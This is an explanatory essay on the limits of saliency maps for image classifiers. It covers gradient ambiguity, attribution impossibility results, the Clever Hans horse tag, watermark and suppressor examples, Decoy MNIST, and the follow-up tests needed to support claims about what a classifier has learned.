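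If the map shows the absolute values of the gradients, the bright pixels also don't show which digit they count towards. With a single output, the probability of a 9 is one minus the probability of a 4, so the gradients for the two digits differ only in sign and the map is the same for both. The highlighted part of the upright may have counted towards a 4, in which case it can't explain why the network chose 9.

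*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "why A?" from "why A rather than B?". If a network with ten outputs misread a 4 as a 9, we would need to answer the second question, so a map for "9" alone would not be enough. The same applies to the misread 8 in LIME's notebook.

Kumar could have tested the explanation directly. The robustness test blackened a random 7 by 7 patch in each image, and placing the patch over the crossbar instead would have shown whether the network used it. Strengthening the crossbar of the misread 4, or clearing any stray ink from its gap, would show which change corrects the label. Counting the correctly classified 4s with an equally faint crossbar on their maps would also help, because if there are many, the faint crossbar doesn't explain the mistake.

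### The same contribution, opposite behaviour

Replacing gradients with contributions measured from a baseline would not solve the problem. Suppose an image consists of one pixel with value x = 0.5, and the baseline is black (x = 0). One scorer computes 2x. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.25, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 0.5. Both score the baseline 0 and the image 1, so any method whose contributions add up to the difference must give the pixel a contribution of 1 in both cases. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises the first score and lowers the second.

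*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example. Its theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, which requires that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the weight it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

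The theorem also requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black baseline usually does for an inked pixel. And the classifier must come from a family of functions that can bend several times between the baseline and the image, as ReLU networks can.

Under these conditions, no rule based only on the weights is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at deciding between two possible behaviours, such as whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. Adding ink to a pixel with a positive weight may not raise the score, and the score may still be sensitive to a pixel with a weight of zero.

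The theorem is a worst-case result over every classifier in the family. Networks trained on digits may not behave like the second scorer above, so their maps may still be informative. But answering the question from a map requires some further assumption about the network. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, which suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical.

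The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to plain gradients when the question is about very small changes. In the one-pixel example, the two scorers have gradients of 2 and −2, so the gradient distinguishes them. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the model many times with the feature changed.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a list of separate weights can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scorer two shows a similar limitation, because its two strokes get 0.5 each and a viewer can't tell from these weights that either stroke would have been enough. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving weights to groups of features instead, and proves that this can represent functions that separate weights cannot.

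### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known case of a saliency map exposing a shortcut comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches. Both were accurate on horses. The network's map marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source.

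The map suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the classifier's decision for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the score depended on the tag. They also searched the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, and distinctively on that class, so the tag was a sign of the label in the data. Together, these findings make a strong case that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

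The neural network was fine-tuned on the same photographs, yet removing the tag hardly changed its decision. So a classifier does not necessarily learn to use a cue that is present in its training data.

Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the faces of the people asking the questions. The evidence for this also came from removing the suspected cue, since Hans could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

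### Watermarks with and without a meaning

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a saliency map would look different if a tag in the image gave no information about the class. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a sign of "dog". In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points.

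They then explained the networks' predictions for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. Their measure is

RIW = average weight per watermark pixel / average weight per pixel in the whole image,

using absolute weights. A value of 1 means that the area got no more than its share. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it gets about 24% of the total weight.

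The table gives the results for integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs, and the networks' performance. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a network rates a random dog as more likely to be a dog than a random cat, so random guessing gives 50.

| Watermark in training | RIW, watermark present | RIW, watermark absent | AUROC, tied to class | AUROC, unrelated to class | AUROC, no watermarks |
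|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 1.8 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Unrelated to class | 1.7 | 1.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 2.4 | 1.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The maps for both the top and middle rows would lead a viewer to suspect a shortcut, but only the networks in the top row had learned one. The networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most weight. An edge filter, which uses no network, scored about 1.7 on the watermarked photographs.

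Clark and colleagues used R² to compare how much the test photograph and the training affected RIW. Across the five explainers they tested, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark had been tied to the class or unrelated to it explained at most 3%. When networks trained without watermarks were included, training explained between 8% and 31%, mainly because those networks gave the watermark extra weight.

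The paper's performance figures suggest a more limited conclusion than its claim that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, largely independently of the model. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 89.8 on clean photographs, 87.1 when half the photographs of each class were watermarked, and 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Their outputs therefore responded to the watermark, so a map that marks it is not necessarily wrong about them. The extra drop when the watermarks were mostly on dogs suggests that the watermark pushed photographs towards "cat" on average, although the networks varied a lot.

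These networks are the clearest counterexample to the argument that if a map highlights a feature, the model must have learned it. The map highlights the watermark, and the score depends on it, but the networks can't have learned it as a sign of anything because it never appeared in their training data.

Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the networks. For example, two watermark pixels might contribute +1 and +1 to the "dog" score in one network, and +1 and −1 in another. The average absolute weight is 1 in both, but the watermark adds 2 to the score in the first and nothing in the second. Clark and colleagues deliberately measured importance without regard to class, but summing the signed contributions over the watermark might have distinguished the networks better.

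In a further experiment, they inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 meant the brightest value instead of the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures and the accuracy were almost the same, but integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now mostly gave the watermark less than its share of weight. This is expected because a baseline of zeros was now white, and the pale watermark is much closer to white than to black. Deconvolution and another version of LRP still gave the watermark extra weight. So for the first three methods, part of the watermark's prominence came from the choice of zero, not from anything the networks had learned.

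### A pixel that helps without being a sign

Some features are unrelated to the label, but a good classifier learns to use them to cancel noise in other features. These features are called suppressors.

Suppose a scanner adds a haze of 0.6 to half of all images, whichever digit they show. Pixel P lies in the gap at the top of a 4, where a 9 has faint ink with a value of 0.4. Pixel Q lies in a corner that is always blank apart from the haze. The classifier's raw score for "9" is P − Q.

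| Image | P | Q | Score (P − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hazy 9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Clean 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazy 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

P and Q together separate the digits perfectly, but neither can do so alone. P isn't enough because a hazy 4 is brighter there than a clean 9, and Q is useless by itself because haze is equally common in both digits.

The gradient is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values gives P and Q equal weight. With a black baseline, the contributions for a hazy 9 are 1.0 and −0.6. Blackening Q raises the score from 0.4 to 1.0, which confirms that the classifier depends on Q. These results are all correct, but the classifier has learned how much haze to subtract, and it would be a mistake to conclude that it treats a bright corner as evidence against a 9.

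Clark and colleagues point out that removal tests favor explainers that mark suppressors. That is reasonable for finding what the score depends on, but not for finding signs of the label. They also warn against "correcting" a classifier that uses a suppressor. Forcing this one to ignore Q would make it confuse hazy 4s with clean 9s. Their own watermark is not a clear example of a suppressor, because the networks that could have learned to subtract it gave it less weight than the networks trained without it.

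### Dependence and association

*Null importance* makes such distinctions precise by defining different ways a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output. It is marginally irrelevant if knowing it alone doesn't help predict the label, and conditionally irrelevant if it doesn't help once all the other features are known. It is irrelevant to risk if the best available model predicts just as well without it, and causally irrelevant if changing it would not change the true outcome. For example, a tag pasted onto a photograph of a car is functionally relevant but causally irrelevant if it makes a classifier label the car a horse.

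Saliency maps concern only the first of these, how the function behaves. The table shows how three of the definitions apply to the examples so far and to two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value.

| Feature | Does the score depend on it? | Is it associated with the label by itself? | Does it add information to the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag, Fisher vector classifier | yes | yes | little, if the horse is visible |
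| Horse tag, neural network | hardly | yes | little, if the horse is visible |
| Watermark absent from training | yes | no | no |
| Suppressor Q | yes | no | yes |
| Stroke pixel and its copy, both used | yes | yes | no |
| Copy that the classifier doesn't use | no | yes | no |

The last two rows follow examples in *Null importance*. If two pixels are always equal, a classifier that uses one and a classifier that averages both give identical scores for every real image. Their maps differ even though the data are the same, so a pixel left blank on a map can still be an excellent predictor of the label.

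Checking whether a highlighted feature is associated with the label by itself can misidentify suppressors, as an example in *Null importance* shows. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent pixels is bright. Neither pixel is associated with the label by itself, but together they determine it. The definitions in the table do not distinguish either pixel from the suppressor Q. Telling them apart requires knowing how the images were produced, for example that a scanner adds haze.

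The paper also compares five explainers on MNIST, using a small pretrained ResNet and ten images of a 0: the five that the network classified most confidently and the five to which it gave the lowest probability. For the confidently classified digits, the gradient and gradient times input maps were close to zero because the probability was saturated, but integrated gradients still produced clear patterns. SHAP's maps were diffuse, while MinSHAP, which uses a pixel's smallest contribution across all orderings instead of its average, marked the area around the digit more clearly.

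All five explained the same network, so the differences can't come from what it had learned about 0s. *Null importance* points out that, even with integrated gradients, a weight of zero doesn't prove that the score is independent of a pixel, because positive and negative effects along the path can cancel. The comparison uses ten images and doesn't measure whether any highlighted pixel is associated with the label "0", which would require counting how often the pixel is inked in 0s and in other digits.

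### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Lapuschkin and colleagues could follow up the tag because it was visible in the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether maps help users who don't know what shortcut to expect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added an artificial shortcut to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

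To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they tested its behaviour directly, without saliency maps. They added the shortcut to images that the network had not assigned to that class and measured the share it then assigned to that class. They classed a network as a shortcut network if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

Four gradient-based explainers could detect the tag and the stripes when the image contained them and the user knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blurred background. When the images didn't contain the shortcut, the maps did not reliably distinguish shortcut networks from normal ones. Similarly, Clark and colleagues found that on photographs without the watermark, the networks that had learned it as a sign of "dog" gave the area where it would appear an RIW of only 1.1, so someone with only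 clean photographs would have seen nothing suspicious.

Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which maps of normal networks made the networks appear to rely on a shortcut. In a study with 200 participants, the researchers told one of two groups about possible shortcuts and asked both whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the shortcut. For the informed group, SmoothGrad maps showed no evidence of helping. The only explanation that did was a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance, and only when the shortcut was visible.

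*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on this task. Both views can be right, because a set of maps may contain information that a person looking at them one by one would miss.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' method SpRAy groups a classifier's heat maps by similarity, so that a person can examine a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps. For a neural network's "aeroplane" class, it found a group of maps that marked the borders of the image. The software had padded the photographs to make them square, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

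### Decoys in the corner

Decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, puts a known shortcut into digit images. Each image has a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images, so a network that relies on it makes many mistakes on them. A highlight on the square is easy to interpret because the dataset's makers put the association there. Without that knowledge, the highlight would be ambiguous, since the square also stands out against the black background.

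Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used a more varied version with greyscale clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographic backgrounds. One of its shortcuts is a coloured square in the upper left corner that matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. To find out what a network relied on, they tested it on images containing only the clothing and on images containing only the shortcut, and calculated

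foreground preference = accuracy with clothing only − accuracy with shortcut only.

A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way did better with only the coloured square than with only the clothing, at all three strengths of the corner shortcut.

They then tried to correct the networks. Penalising weight outside the clothing, or rewarding maps that matched its outline, raised the share of weight on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Someone who judged the networks by their maps would have preferred the less effective correction. More generally, people can manipulate saliency maps without changing a model's behaviour to the same degree.

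### Which claims a map can support, and with what tests

A highlighted region is a good reason to test what the model has learned. The table lists claims people might make after seeing a saliency map and the evidence each claim needs.

| Claim | Follow-up test |
|---|---|
| The score for this image depends on these pixels | Replace them using several fills, and make the same change elsewhere as a control |
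| This feature caused this mistake | Change only that feature and see whether the label is corrected |
| The classifier relies on this feature in general | Add it to many images and remove it from others, and repeat with an equally conspicuous feature |
| The classifier learned this feature as a sign of the label | Also check that it accompanied the label in training, and test the classifier where it no longer does |
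| The classifier doesn't use an area without highlights | Add or change something there |

A classifier can react to almost anything unusual, so a test of one feature should include a control feature that is equally conspicuous. Suppose adding a hospital's tag changes the label in 90% of X-rays. If a meaningless tag of the same size and brightness changes the label in 5%, the classifier is responding to something specific about the hospital's tag. If the meaningless tag also changes the label in 90%, the meaning of the hospital's tag is probably irrelevant.

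A drop in performance alone does not show that a classifier learned a feature as a sign of the label. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, adding watermarks hurt the networks that had never seen them as well as those that had learned them as a sign of "dog". But the networks that had learned the sign did best when the watermark was tied to the class and worst when it was unrelated, while the networks that had never seen a watermark did best without one and worst when it was tied to the class. Only a feature learned as a sign of the label should help while it is tied to the class and hurt once it no longer is.

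A developer can get stronger evidence by removing the association from the training images, training several new networks and checking whether they still respond to the feature in the same way. If the response disappears, the association was probably its source. The new networks may differ from the original in other respects, so a developer can also compare them with several networks retrained on the unaltered images.

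Someone who can only submit images and read the scores can run the first three tests in the table and the last one. To establish what the classifier learned, they also need the training data, or at least reliable information about which features appeared with which labels.
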